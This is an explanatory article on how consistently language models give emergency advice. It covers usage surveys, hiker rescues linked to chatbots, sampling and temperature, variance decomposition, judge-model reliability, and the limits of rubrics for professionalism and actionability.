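# Consistency in emergency advice from language models

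## Emergency advice from language models

Emergency advice from language models is guidance that a program such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude writes for someone in danger who wants to know what to do. For example, someone whose flat is near a rising river might ask how to keep the water out right now. Diallo, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) put such a question to two models in *RESPONSE*, a collection of disaster questions. Claude 3, from Anthropic, answered "sandbag or barricade entrances and low-lying areas". GPT-4, from OpenAI, answered "avoid contact, report to authorities immediately".

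Someone with a few sandbags, or anything else that will block a doorway, can act on Claude 3's answer at once, provided there is still time and they have not been ordered to leave. GPT-4's answer is not exactly false, but the person still has to work out what to avoid contact with, which authority to call, and what to do about the door in the meantime. The researchers limited both models to 15 words, so brevity does not explain the difference. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones would probably handle this question better. The example still illustrates a more general problem, which is that the person by the river receives one answer and acts on it, whatever the model's answers are like on average.

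Emergency advice covers first aid, such as how to give CPR or stop heavy bleeding. It also covers whether a symptom needs urgent care or can wait, whether to evacuate or take shelter, and where to find help. Emergency planners use the term "protective action" for what a person then does to avoid harm. Advice that comes before the danger, such as how much water to carry up a mountain, is a borderline case. It matters here because people's safety may depend on it hours later, when they have no signal to ask again.

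People get emergency advice from several kinds of language model systems, of which general chatbots are the most visible. In a December 2025 survey by Rock Health, 23% of respondents used ChatGPT for health information and 15% used Gemini, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024*. Their makers have since added health features. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in July that users in the United States could connect their medical records for ChatGPT to use in its answers.

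Agency assistants are chatbots that a public body, such as a city's emergency office, runs on its own site and supplies with its own documents. Agencies also use AI internally. Aspen Digital's *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (2026) describes emergency managers who use AI-supported tools alongside older ones and are both hopeful and sceptical about the technology. Offline apps store a smaller model on the phone. They keep working when a storm has brought down the mobile network, but they cannot fetch new warnings without a connection.

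### How many people ask

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) found that 51% of American adults used chatbots in June 2026. In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used one, though the question was worded slightly differently.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), based on the same June survey, reports that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. Use falls with age, from 44% of those under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over. A quarter of all adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. That last purpose comes closest to emergency advice, because a wrong answer can keep someone at home who should be in hospital.

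In a February and March poll by KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, 32% of adults said they had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, and 16% had used it to help decide whether to seek care. Among those who asked about physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider, so roughly four in ten had no professional check the answer. The most common major reason for using AI was to get quick or immediate advice, cited by 65% of users. A second KFF (2026) poll, in May, found 29% using AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The decisions are often ordinary. PBS quoted an assistant principal, who works up to 70 hours a week and uses ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to judge whether an ailment needs an appointment or can be watched.

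The companies' own counts are much larger because they are global. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) stated in January that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT a healthcare question every day, and that one in four of its 800 million regular users asks one each week. In July, OpenAI put the weekly figure at more than 300 million people, according to IT之家's *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026), a Chinese technology news item.

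OpenAI also reported that seven in ten American health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defined as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. That is only slightly more than the 63% or so that would fall outside those hours if conversations were spread evenly across the day. The company also counted more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week from places over 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital.

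Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* independently supports this, using a year of ChatGPT conversations that a panel of Americans shared with researchers. About one in ten conversations was mainly about health, a larger share than for any other subject. That share peaked at about one in eight around 5 and 6 in the morning.

None of these figures separates emergencies from questions about lab results or diets. There is even less data on disasters, and the closest figures concern news. Only 1% of American adults go first to a chatbot to learn more about breaking news, according to a 2025 Pew survey summarised in PRSA's *Breaking News Paths* (2026). In a February 2026 Pew survey relayed by the Social Science Research Council, 13% get news from chatbots at all. Neither survey covered floods or fires, and someone who never gets news from a chatbot might still ask one whether to evacuate.

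### People who acted on the advice

On 31 August 2026, climbing rangers reached three stranded hikers in Mud Creek Canyon, on Mount Shasta in northern California. The hikers, all novices, told the Siskiyou County Sheriff's Office that they had relied heavily on Gemini, Google's chatbot, for the route and for what to pack. According to the sheriff's timeline in ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026), they left camp with daypacks at 3 a.m. on Sunday, planning an eight-hour ascent. They reached the summit sixteen hours later, at 7 p.m., seven hours past the recommended time for turning back. They lost the route in the dark, one of them injured a knee in a fall, and they spent the night in the canyon.

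The sheriff's office called relying on Gemini a "critical misstep" because the hikers had followed its advice to bring far less food and water than they needed. Moon (2026), in *PSA*, reported that the eight-hour estimate also came from Gemini. Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, was less critical of the advice. "It wasn't terrible information," he said in Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026), adding that the hikers had shown poor mountain sense.

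Both views can be right. A packing list may be enough for an eight-hour hike but not for a slow group that ends up out overnight, and the hikers themselves decided to continue past noon. The reports are based on what the three told deputies and rangers, not on the chat itself, so they do not establish whether the hikers told Gemini how inexperienced they were.

Other backcountry cases are just as hard to attribute to a chatbot. *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026) described a man at a Shasta trailhead with an AI-generated map that put prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain, and another visitor who pitched her tent near a "No Camping" sign because a chatbot had told her she could. In October a helicopter crew lifted a 16-year-old from a ledge on Crown Mountain in British Columbia. *Teenager Rescued After Using Claude AI to Plot Route* (Haro,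 2026) relayed first reports that Claude had sent him off course. Two days later, *Teen Hiker Rescued in British Columbia Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Haro, 2026) reported that the hiker disputed this, saying he had spent three days planning with Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails and had used Claude mostly for packing.

There is no clear sign yet that chatbots have made rescues more frequent. The superintendent of Grand Teton National Park told Peterson that the share of visitors who report using AI for travel information had risen from zero to 26% in a year. Yet Meyers's office, which averages a dozen rescues a year, expected a typical year in 2026. Wyoming had 312 search-and-rescue calls by late October, compared with 466 in all of 2025, although comparing part of a year with a full year proves little.

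Some people have acted on a chatbot's advice and been better off for it. OpenAI describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, had suddenly lost vision. The family blamed fatigue. ChatGPT suggested dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke, a reading confirmed the high pressure, and the mother went to hospital. OpenAI chose that story for its own report, but TechRadar's *We almost let my dad sleep through a stroke* describes a similar case, in which a family credits ChatGPT with making them act in time. These accounts don't show how often the advice is good, but they do show that people act on it when the stakes are high.

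### How a model writes an answer, and why the answer changes

A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, it uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many current models write out their reasoning in this way before writing the answer.

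The software usually picks each token partly by chance. Suppose that after "If you smell gas," a model gives "leave" a probability of 60%, "open" 30% and "call" 10% (the numbers are invented). With these probabilities unadjusted, about thirty answers in a hundred would begin with opening something, presumably a window, instead of getting out. The first word then influences all the words after it. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, the three options become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most likely token, which is why Diallo and colleagues chose that setting "for maximum consistency". Even then, tiny rounding differences in the computation can occasionally change the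 choice. People who use a chatbot through its app generally cannot change the temperature.

Besides chance, a model's answer depends on all the text it receives, including the wording of the question, the earlier conversation, any hidden instructions from the developer and any files the user adds. "My chest feels tight" and "I think I'm having a heart attack" can therefore lead to different answers. Even a detail that ought not to matter can change what the user sees. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* describes a test of ChatGPT Health in which a suicide helpline banner disappeared when researchers added normal lab results to the same patient's words.

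Retrieval means that software fetches trusted documents or live data and gives them to the model before it answers. Without it, the model has only what it learned in training, which ended months earlier and may have included little about the user's town. State of the Planet, Columbia University's climate news site, lists outdated, incomplete or locally irrelevant training data among the recurring weaknesses of disaster chatbots. Retrieval can supply a flood warning issued ten minutes ago, but two people who type the same question may then get different advice because the search returned different pages or, where medical records are connected, because their records differ.

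Finally, companies replace the model behind an app, often without any change that a user would notice. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* that OpenAI said in June 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default in free ChatGPT, had come to perform about as well as its most advanced models on the company's own health tests. If those tests are a fair guide, this was an improvement, but it also meant that someone who asked about the same symptom in spring and again in summer might well have received different advice.

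### Averages, spread and judge models

To compare answers, researchers give each one a score. The mean, or average, is the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

Two language models can have the same average score on emergency questions but differ in consistency. Suppose model A scores 8, 7, 7, 7 and 6 out of 10 on five questions, and model B scores 10, 9, 8, 5 and 3. Both have a mean of 7, but their standard deviations are about 0.6 and 2.6. The person who receives the answer that scored 3 doesn't benefit from someone else receiving the 10. Researchers who test models on crisis response have begun to treat low spread as a measure of quality in its own right.

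Having human experts score answers is slow and expensive. Older automatic measures compare an answer's wording with a reference answer, but Diallo and colleagues found that none of the common ones properly distinguished good disaster advice from bad. They therefore also used a judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's answers. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, rated each answer from 1 to 5 on its use of resources, on whether the action was feasible at that time and place, and on its effect on the individual. Its overall judgements had a correlation of 0.82 with those of human raters, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. This agreement is close, but not close enough to trust the judge on any single answer. Because the judge is itself a language model, its scores can shift with wording and chance in the ways described above, so some of the spread that a study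 measures may come from the judge.

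## What it means for advice to be consistent

Consistency here means low variation in the quality of emergency advice when one thing changes and everything else stays the same, as far as possible. That one thing can be the scenario, the run, the wording, the person asking or the version of the model. A low standard deviation doesn't show which of these the researchers changed between scores, and the word "consistent" means little without that information. For example, a model might give the same sound answer every time someone asks about a nosebleed and still give poor advice about floods.

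### What can change

Consistency across scenarios means that a model's advice is about equally good for different kinds of emergency, such as an asthma attack, a flood warning and a person trapped under rubble. The answers have to differ, so only their scores can be compared.

Consistency across repeated runs is how similar a model's answers are when it gets the same question, word for word, with the same settings. If ten people typed "my dad collapsed and isn't breathing" at the same moment, any differences between the answers would be due to chance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "consistency" only for this kind and calls stability under rewording "robustness". A model can therefore score high on consistency in this sense without being tested on reworded questions.

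Consistency across repeated runs is also easy to measure badly. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked judge models to score the same answers several times and at first got identical responses in 99.8% of the repeats. The service that passed on the requests had stored the first response and sent it back each time. A researcher who missed this would have concluded that the judges almost always gave the same response.

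To test consistency across wordings, a researcher keeps the facts the same and changes only the wording. "My son is having an asthma attack and his inhaler isn't helping" and "kid cant breathe, asthma, puffer not working" describe the same emergency. "My son is wheezing" leaves out the failed inhaler, so it describes a different situation and might reasonably get a calmer answer. *RoParQ* (2025) took the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across rewordings of each question, averaged it across questions, and converted the average to a score that rises by one each time the average halves.

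Consistency across askers means that people in the same emergency get equally good advice whoever they are. Someone's accent or income should not change the advice they get about a gas leak, but other facts about them should change the advice. Howard County, Maryland, tells people in an earthquake to drop to their hands and knees, but tells wheelchair users to lock their wheels and stay seated until the shaking stops. If a model told everyone to drop, its advice would be identical for everyone but worse for wheelchair users.

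Finally, a company may replace the model, edit its hidden instructions or update the documents it retrieves. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence of reliability expires when any of these changes, so developers need to retest the affected parts. But an answer that stays the same can become wrong when medical guidelines change. In October 2025, the American Heart Association (2025) stopped recommending the long-used two-finger technique for infant CPR and began recommending back blows before abdominal thrusts for a child with a severe airway blockage.

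### Four assistants

Suppose four assistants answer questions about four emergencies many times, and someone scores each answer from 0 to 10. The scores below are invented. Variance is the square of the standard deviation.

| Assistant | Asthma attack | Flood warning | House fire | Drowning | Mean | Variance between scenarios | Variance within scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
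| B | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 13.5 | 0 |
| C | 10 or 4 | 10 or 4 | 10 or 4 | 10 or 4 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A, B and C all average 7. Splitting the variance into two parts shows how they differ. The between-scenario part is the variance of the four scenario averages. The within-scenario part is the variance of repeated answers to one scenario, averaged over the four. If every scenario has the same number of answers, the two parts add up to the total variance.

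B's scenario averages lie 3, 3, 0 and 6 points from 7, so its between-scenario variance is the average of 9, 9, 0 and 36, which is 13.5. B never changes its answer to a given question, so its within-scenario variance is zero. C gives a 10 or a 4 with equal probability, whatever the emergency. Each scenario averages 7 in the long run, so C's between-scenario variance is zero. Every answer lies 3 points from 7, so its within-scenario variance is 9.

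B fails only people dealing with a drowning, but it fails them every time. Asking again doesn't help them, and hearing the same advice twice may make them trust it more. C can fail anyone, and someone who asks it twice has an even chance of getting one good answer and one poor one. They would then have to choose between the two during the emergency.

C has a lower total variance than B, 9 against 13.5, but it isn't necessarily safer. If an answer needs at least 5 points to be worth acting on, and the four emergencies are equally common, B's answers fall short for one person in four and C's for one in two. This is why some researchers also measure the worst answers directly.

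Rabanser and colleagues point out that two AI systems can be equally accurate even if one fails predictably on certain tasks and the other fails at random. They prefer predictable failures, such as B's, as safety engineers do in aviation and nuclear power. A developer who knows about B's weakness could answer every drowning question with a fixed text that doctors have approved, but C has no single weakness to fix. This advantage depends on someone having tested drowning and acted on the result, because until then B gives its worst advice to everyone who asks about a drowning.

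D is perfectly consistent across scenarios and runs, but it's useless. Even C's bad answers are better than D's. Consistent failure also gets a perfect score on the measure that Rabanser and colleagues use for repeated runs. For each task, they take the success rate p and calculate (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With 5 points as the pass mark, A, B and D all score 1, and C scores 0. The researchers intended this, because they wanted to measure reliability separately from ability. In their tests of 15 models, recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

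Real models can resemble D to some degree. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that several models gave highly consistent answers when questions were reworded, often with low accuracy.

A researcher needs at least two runs per scenario to tell B from C. In a single run, C might score 10, 10, 4 and 4, which looks like an assistant with two weak subjects. Even with five runs per scenario, C's scenario averages would differ by chance, with a variance of about 9 ÷ 5, or 1.8. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, correct for this by dividing the within-problem variance by the number of runs and subtracting the result from the variance of the averages.

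The researchers applied the method to 16 models. Each model tried to solve 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the typical model, differences between problems accounted for about three quarters of the variance. These models were much more like B than like C. I would not assume the same of emergency advice, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't, and they set a low temperature, which makes repeated answers more alike.

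### Adding wordings and judges

Scores can vary with more than the scenario and the run. Researchers in educational testing developed generalizability theory to separate differences between students from differences between tasks and examiners. Researchers can use it to divide the variance in scores among all the factors a study varies, and among their interactions, in which two factors together have an effect that neither has alone. For example, if typing errors lower an assistant's scores in every emergency, that is a wording effect, but if they lower scores only for asthma questions, it is an interaction between scenario and wording.

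Suppose that an assistant's scores have a total variance of 10, made up as follows (again, the numbers are invented):

| Source | Variance | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 4 | Flood advice is worse than burns advice |
| Wording | 1 | Typing errors lower every score |
| Scenario and wording together | 2 | Typing errors matter only for asthma |
| Judge | 0.5 | One judge is harsher about everything |
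| Scenario and judge together | 1.5 | One judge is harsher only about floods |
| Repeated runs | 1 | The same question gets better and worse answers |

A researcher who used one wording and one judge would find a variance of 7.5 between scenarios, because that figure would include the scenario's interactions with wording and with judge as well as the true variance of 4. The general effects of wording and judge would not show up, since neither would change.

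Researchers should also treat these sources of variation differently. Someone in an emergency types one wording and relies on the answer, so variation across wordings is a fault in the advice and belongs in the reported figure. Variation across judges is measurement error, which researchers should reduce by averaging scores from several judges. Using three judges instead of one would reduce the 1.5 in the table to 0.5.

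Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows that repeated runs alone can be misleading. The tutorial uses simulated scores for 120 short texts, which three judge models rate five times under each of four versions of the instructions. Repeated ratings by the same judge with the same instructions agree closely, at about 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. The reliability of a single rating drops to 0.74 once Kishore accounts for the other judges and instructions that a researcher might equally well have chosen. Because the scores are simulated, these figures illustrate the method and don't describe any real judge.

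Anand applied the theory to 350,000 real judgements of AI systems' answers. Adding questions doesn't remove a judge's preference for a particular system, because the preference affects the score on every question. This limits how reliable a comparison with a single judge can be. The ceiling is the variance between systems divided by the sum of that variance and the variance from judges favouring different systems. On MT-Bench, a common set of chatbot questions, it was about 0.80 with a pool of six current judge models and 0.60 with a wider pool that included a deliberately weak one. A study that scores thousands of emergency answers with one judge could therefore still rank the assistants wrongly. Asking judges to choose between two answers, instead of scoring each alone, raised the ceiling to 0.99, but judges then favoured whichever answer came first.

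Judges can also agree with one another and still be wrong. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into the simulated judges, and only a direct test of length detected it. The checks of reliability and agreement all missed it. A judge with that preference would reliably give extra points to a wordy answer about CPR, even though someone giving CPR has no time to read it.

### When the right advice differs

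One way to measure consistency is to check whether answers match. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), researchers gave 42 models 30 open-ended prompts and several rewordings of each, then measured how similar the responses were in meaning. Similarity averaged 0.82 for repeated responses to one prompt and 0.78 across rewordings. These figures measure only how similar the content is, so a set of equally bad answers could score just as high.

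Answers can also differ without any change in quality. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models gave conflicting answers in up to 47% of sets of reworded questions, but that at most 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. Part of the gap could come from answers that conflict but are all wrong. Two answers can also differ in style and both deserve full marks, since a nurse and a frightened ten-year-old might need different words for the same steps.

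Official guidance provides harder tests, because in some emergencies identical advice would put people in danger.

**Earthquake and tsunami.** During the shaking, people should drop, take cover and hold on. The US Geological Survey (USGS) poster *Know the Signs* (2025) says people on the coast should then go immediately to high ground or inland, because the shaking is itself the tsunami warning. City of Middletown's *Stay Safe in a Tsunami* adds that they should not wait for an official warning or evacuation order. The right advice therefore changes within minutes and depends on how far the person is from the sea. It also varies by country. In New Zealand, *Staying informed during an emergency*, from the Wellington region's emergency office (WREMO), says people should leave after a quake that lasts more than a minute or is strong enough to knock someone over.

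A good answer about a wildfire or chemical release has to start from where the person is and what local officials have ordered. Salt Lake County Emergency Management tells residents near a wildfire to evacuate immediately if the authorities say so. After a chemical release, officials may instead ask people to stay indoors. Boston University advises those people to close doors, windows and vents and turn off the air conditioning, and advises drivers to stop and find shelter in a permanent building. *During an Emergency*, from the Town of Westlock in Alberta, gives similar instructions for sheltering. But *Hazardous Materials Incidents*, a US government page archived in 2020, told people caught outside to stay upwind and uphill and get at least half a mile away.

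The National Weather Service's *Weather Safety* page advises people to go to the basement or an interior room on the lowest floor in a tornado, but to go higher in a flash flood, so the advice conflicts when both happen at once. Henderson and Nielsen (2023) note that warning systems have historically dealt with one hazard at a time, although people often face several at once. Physics Today's *When tornadoes and flash floods occur simultaneously* describes a storm in which a tornado killed 8 people and flash flooding killed 13 more.

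No single instruction is right for everyone when a tornado and flooding threaten at once. FOX Weather's *Stay or go?* quotes the view that 90% of people should put the tornado first, because it is the more immediate danger, but that people should judge their own surroundings. A forecaster at the National Weather Service in Houston added that every situation is different. Someone whose basement is filling with water needs different advice from a neighbour on dry ground, so a scoring key that accepts only "go to the basement" would reward dangerous advice.

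When an adult collapses, the American Heart Association wants emergency call-takers to coach bystanders in hands-only CPR (chest compressions without rescue breaths). Drowning is different because the heart stops for lack of oxygen. In its drowning update, the American Heart Association (2024) recommends breaths and compressions for everyone, and says rescuers should not delay CPR to fetch a defibrillator. The summary of the 2025 guidelines lists no change to this advice.

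However, the same update accepts hands-only CPR for a drowning if the rescuer is untrained, unwilling or unable to give breaths, so the best answer depends on the rescuer as well as the patient. Official wording also varies. An American Heart Association news item, *CPR with rescue breaths vital to resuscitation after drowning, new guidelines say* (2024), says trained rescuers "should" begin with breaths, while the update says only that this "may be reasonable". The European Resuscitation Council's *ERC Guidelines 2025* (2025) booklet also notes small differences between countries in how people start CPR, and leaves the details to local protocols.

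Researchers who want to compare quality across these emergencies need a separate scoring key for each one that accounts for the place, the date and the rescuer's training. But a 7 for drowning and a 7 for flooding represent equal quality only if the two keys are equally strict. If the drowning key were stricter, some of assistant B's between-scenario variance of 13.5 would come from the key rather than the advice.

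## Professionalism and actionability

A scoring key must also specify which qualities earn points. *A Dynamic Fusion Model for Consistent Crisis Response* (Song, Anik and colleagues, 2025) scores answers on professionalism, actionability and relevance to measure how consistently models respond to people caught in hurricanes. It defines professionalism as how well an answer conveys authority, credibility and a well-founded basis, and actionability as how well it gives clear, practical steps for the person's problem. Relevance is simpler to score because a program can estimate it by comparing the answer with the request.

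The researchers found no established automatic measure of professionalism or actionability, so they wrote a three-point scale for each. The meaning of the scores depends on which qualities earn points on those scales. Both ideas predate chatbots, and there is earlier research on the actionability of public warnings and patient leaflets.

### The parts of a usable warning

In the United States, officials can send a short text, a Wireless Emergency Alert, to phones in a threatened area. Jeannette Sutton, a researcher at the University at Albany, studies what these messages need to contain. Sutton's slides for EENA (2025), the European Emergency Number Association, take alert writers through the parts in order:

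- the source, which should be a sender people know, named without acronyms
- the hazard, in non-technical words, and what it is doing
- the place, described with boundaries and landmarks that people recognise
- the time and day when the hazard will arrive or people should act
- the protective action, described clearly enough to carry out

The slides add a link or phone number for more information. People who get an incomplete warning tend to look for the missing facts before they act, which delays them. Sutton, Walpole and colleagues report in *Content Mapping* that a large majority of Wireless Emergency Alerts leave out something from these five areas.

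In the *Content Mapping* experiment, researchers wrote alerts about a wildfire and a chemical release, then compared the complete message with versions that lacked the source, hazard, place, time or guidance. The effect of an omission depended on the hazard, so a scorer who took off one point for any missing part would give the same penalty to omissions with different effects.

An alert can also contain every part and still be hard to use. Snair, Miller and Erwin's *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI* includes a made-up example of a typical bad alert, about a train derailment. It gives a sender (RCEMA), a hazard (anhydrous ammonia), an area, a time and an action, but the action is to "initiate SIP protocols", and many people won't know that SIP stands for shelter in place. A wildfire example in PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* is much easier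 to follow. It tells people to "EVACUATE NOW using Highway 15 south" and names a road that the fire has already blocked.

*The Warning Lexicon* (Sutton, Olson and Waugh, 2023) provides standard wording, checked by experts, to help officials avoid jargon. It covers 48 hazards and has 112 statements of protective action, which a writer can combine into a message or prepare as templates. In *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025) argue for standardising the alerts themselves. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) hired Sutton's team in 2021 to build an online tool that prompts writers for each part of an alert, according to *Local officials have a powerful tool to warn residents of emergencies* (2025).

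An official writes one message for everyone in an area, while a chatbot answers one person, who has usually named the hazard already (for example, "there's a fire in my kitchen"), so the reply doesn't need to identify it. However, the chatbot may not know where the person is or what officials have ordered.

### Scoring instructions for patients

The best-known scale for actionability comes from health leaflets. Shoemaker, Wolf and Brach (2013), in *The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) and User's Guide*, call a document actionable if people of different backgrounds and levels of health literacy can identify what to do from it. For printed materials, a rater agrees or disagrees with seven statements about actionability:

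1. The material clearly identifies at least one action the reader can take.
2. It addresses the reader directly when describing actions.
3. It breaks actions into manageable, explicit steps.
4. It provides a tangible tool, such as a checklist, wherever one could help.
5. It gives simple instructions or examples for any calculation.
6. It explains how to use any charts, tables or diagrams to take action.
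7. It uses visual aids wherever they could make the instructions easier to act on.

Each statement earns 1 point if the rater agrees with it and 0 if the rater disagrees. The rater can mark the fifth and sixth statements "not applicable" if the material has no calculations or charts. The score is the percentage of possible points earned. Separate statements cover how easy the material is to understand. According to *What Is the PEMAT?* by AHRQ, the US agency that commissioned the tool, untrained raters tested it over four rounds, and it showed strong reliability among raters.

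Suppose a chatbot tells someone who smells gas: "Leave the house now. Don't touch any switches. Once you are well away, call the gas emergency line." The answer meets the first three statements. If a rater thinks a checklist and a picture would have helped, it fails the fourth and seventh, and scores 3 out of 5, or 60%. That is harsh for an answer someone can follow at once, but the tool's designers made it for leaflets. None of the seven statements is about whether the instructions are correct, so a clear leaflet with the wrong dose could score 100%.

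### Tone, expertise and correctness

Song and colleagues base their idea of professionalism on research into crisis intervention and the role of outside experts. In *CrisiText*, Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) used guidelines for public warnings to generate messages with a language model. The guidelines draw on a panel of 17 emergency specialists. One of their goals, believability, is related to professionalism. A message gains believability by naming a source that people already know and trust.

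"Professional" can describe an answer's tone, its signs of expertise, or its accuracy, and these don't always occur together. For example, an answer about infant CPR might calmly explain the two-finger technique in numbered steps and attribute it to the American Heart Association. Its tone is good and it shows signs of expertise, but the association no longer recommends that technique. A neighbour who texts "heel of one hand, middle of chest, push hard and fast" shows no expertise but describes the current technique correctly.

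People find it hard to judge professionalism and actionability separately. Gonella and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write a good version of each warning, then versions with an alarming tone, bad instructions or both. Online workers compared pairs of messages on one quality at a time. When judging only tone, they preferred the good message to one with a proper tone but bad instructions 87% of the time. When judging only instructions, they preferred the good message to one with sound instructions but an alarming tone 80% of the time. If they had judged each quality separately, these comparisons should have split roughly evenly. Some of the preference may have been justified, because the model wrote each version separately and the parts meant to match could differ. Meta's Llama 3.3, used as a judge, showed much the same pattern, at 89% and 74%.

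### The three-point scales

Song and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-4o mini, the following criteria, shortened here.

| Score | Professionalism | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Vague and without detail; names no specific organisation and gives no actionable information | No practical guidance; may be off-topic or only acknowledge the problem |
| 1 | Some professional elements, such as a general organisation, but not what it offers or how to reach it | Some guidance, but incomplete, unclear or too general to act on effectively |
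| 2 | Well structured; names specific organisations and programmes, explains their relevance and includes real contact information | Detailed steps the person can take immediately, with direct actions, useful resources or concrete advice |

The two scales overlap. The professionalism scale includes "actionable information", and "useful resources" can raise the actionability score. The paper's illustration of an actionable answer mentions phone numbers and website links, which an answer also needs to score 2 for professionalism. Adding a relief organisation's name and number can therefore raise both scores, although it gives the person only one new piece of help. The scales still measure partly different things, since one method in the study averaged 0.98 out of 1 for actionability and only 0.50 for professionalism.

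Professionalism and actionability both largely leave out correctness. The paper introduces professionalism by describing responses that are "accurate, reliable, and credible". The criteria call for "reliable" information and "real" contact details, but they include no facts for the judge to check an answer against.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a flood has stranded a man on his roof. One answer names the county's emergency office, explains that it coordinates boat rescues, and gives a phone number that the model invented. Another reads, "Call 911. Tell them how many of you are on the roof. Wave something bright." The first answer would probably get 2 on both scales. The second deserves 2 for actionability but might get only 1 for professionalism, because it doesn't explain what the service offers. The first would then score higher in total, 4 against 3, even though its phone number doesn't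 work.

The second case is a parent who types that their baby is choking and can't breathe. The chatbot replies, "Five back blows. Five chest thrusts. Repeat. Call 911." This is correct and quick to read, but it's cold, and a judge could fairly mark it down for not explaining how to hold the baby. Neither scale accounts for the parent's state of mind. A few words such as "you can do this" might help a parent who has frozen, but they wouldn't raise either score. A paragraph of sympathy before the back blows would be much worse than none, because it would delay the instructions.

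In the third case, someone asks whether the bridge out of town is still open, and the model has no live road data. "I don't know" is true but would score 0 on both scales. Song and colleagues had instructed their models to say "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer, then described some of these replies as evasive. A bare "I don't know" does leave the person without a next step. A better answer would say that the model has no data on current closures, explain how to check, and warn against driving through floodwater. That answer could score well on both scales, but so could a confident, detailed route over a bridge that has washed away.

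The last case is a long answer to someone with only seconds to act. The study capped answers at 256 tokens, or roughly 190 English words, which take most adults about 45 seconds to read. That is reasonable for someone looking for a shelter but too long for someone whose pan is on fire. The study also had the models add an explanation after every step, which makes an answer look more professional but delays the next instruction. A scorer could check whether the first sentence contains the most urgent action and set a length limit for each emergency.

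### What a judge model can detect

A judge model working only from the text can detect jargon, a missing action, contradictory steps, and some factual errors. It needs more information, or a way to look things up, to check whether a phone number works, whether a shelter has space tonight, or whether the person asking can walk.

Song and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o mini, against human labels. Two doctoral students scored 100 answers, an expert settled the final labels, and the judge's labels matched them well beyond chance (a kappa of at least 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the students used the same definitions as the judge, so the match shows that GPT-4o mini applies the criteria much as people do, not that the criteria identify wrong advice.

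Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that directly for medical advice in *When Rubrics Fail*. They took answers written by OpenAI's o3 model and had another model add a single error to each, drawn from 13 types such as a wrong dose, without changing the rest. A judge then scored both versions with the same rubric, a list of criteria for awarding points. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, looked at 117 of the pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they said the error would change the diagnosis or the care.

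The most common result was a tie, which means the error had no effect on the score. The researchers added the share of pairs in which the original scored higher to half the share of ties, so a perfect rubric would get 1 and guessing would get 0.5. The rubrics in HealthBench, a large set of health conversations from OpenAI, got 0.599. A rubric would get about the same result if the original scored higher in 30% of pairs, the version with the error scored higher in 10%, and 60% tied (these percentages are invented). The rubrics in HealthBench Professional, a related test with far fewer criteria per question, got close to 0.5.

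The rubrics often covered under-triage and wrong treatments, but wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors they caught least often. Clinicians agreed strongly that these two errors could change care. This is worrying for emergency advice, much of which is numbers, such as how many puffs of an inhaler to take or how long to cool a burn.

Specific criteria helped because they gave the judge a fact to check. In a separate test with 490 pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from the most detailed rubrics. Ties on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. With general criteria, the result depended more on the judge's existing knowledge. Song and colleagues' scales are also general, with the same wording for every request, so I expect them to miss many factual errors. However, the medical study used planted errors, and errors that models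 make on their own may be easier or harder to detect.

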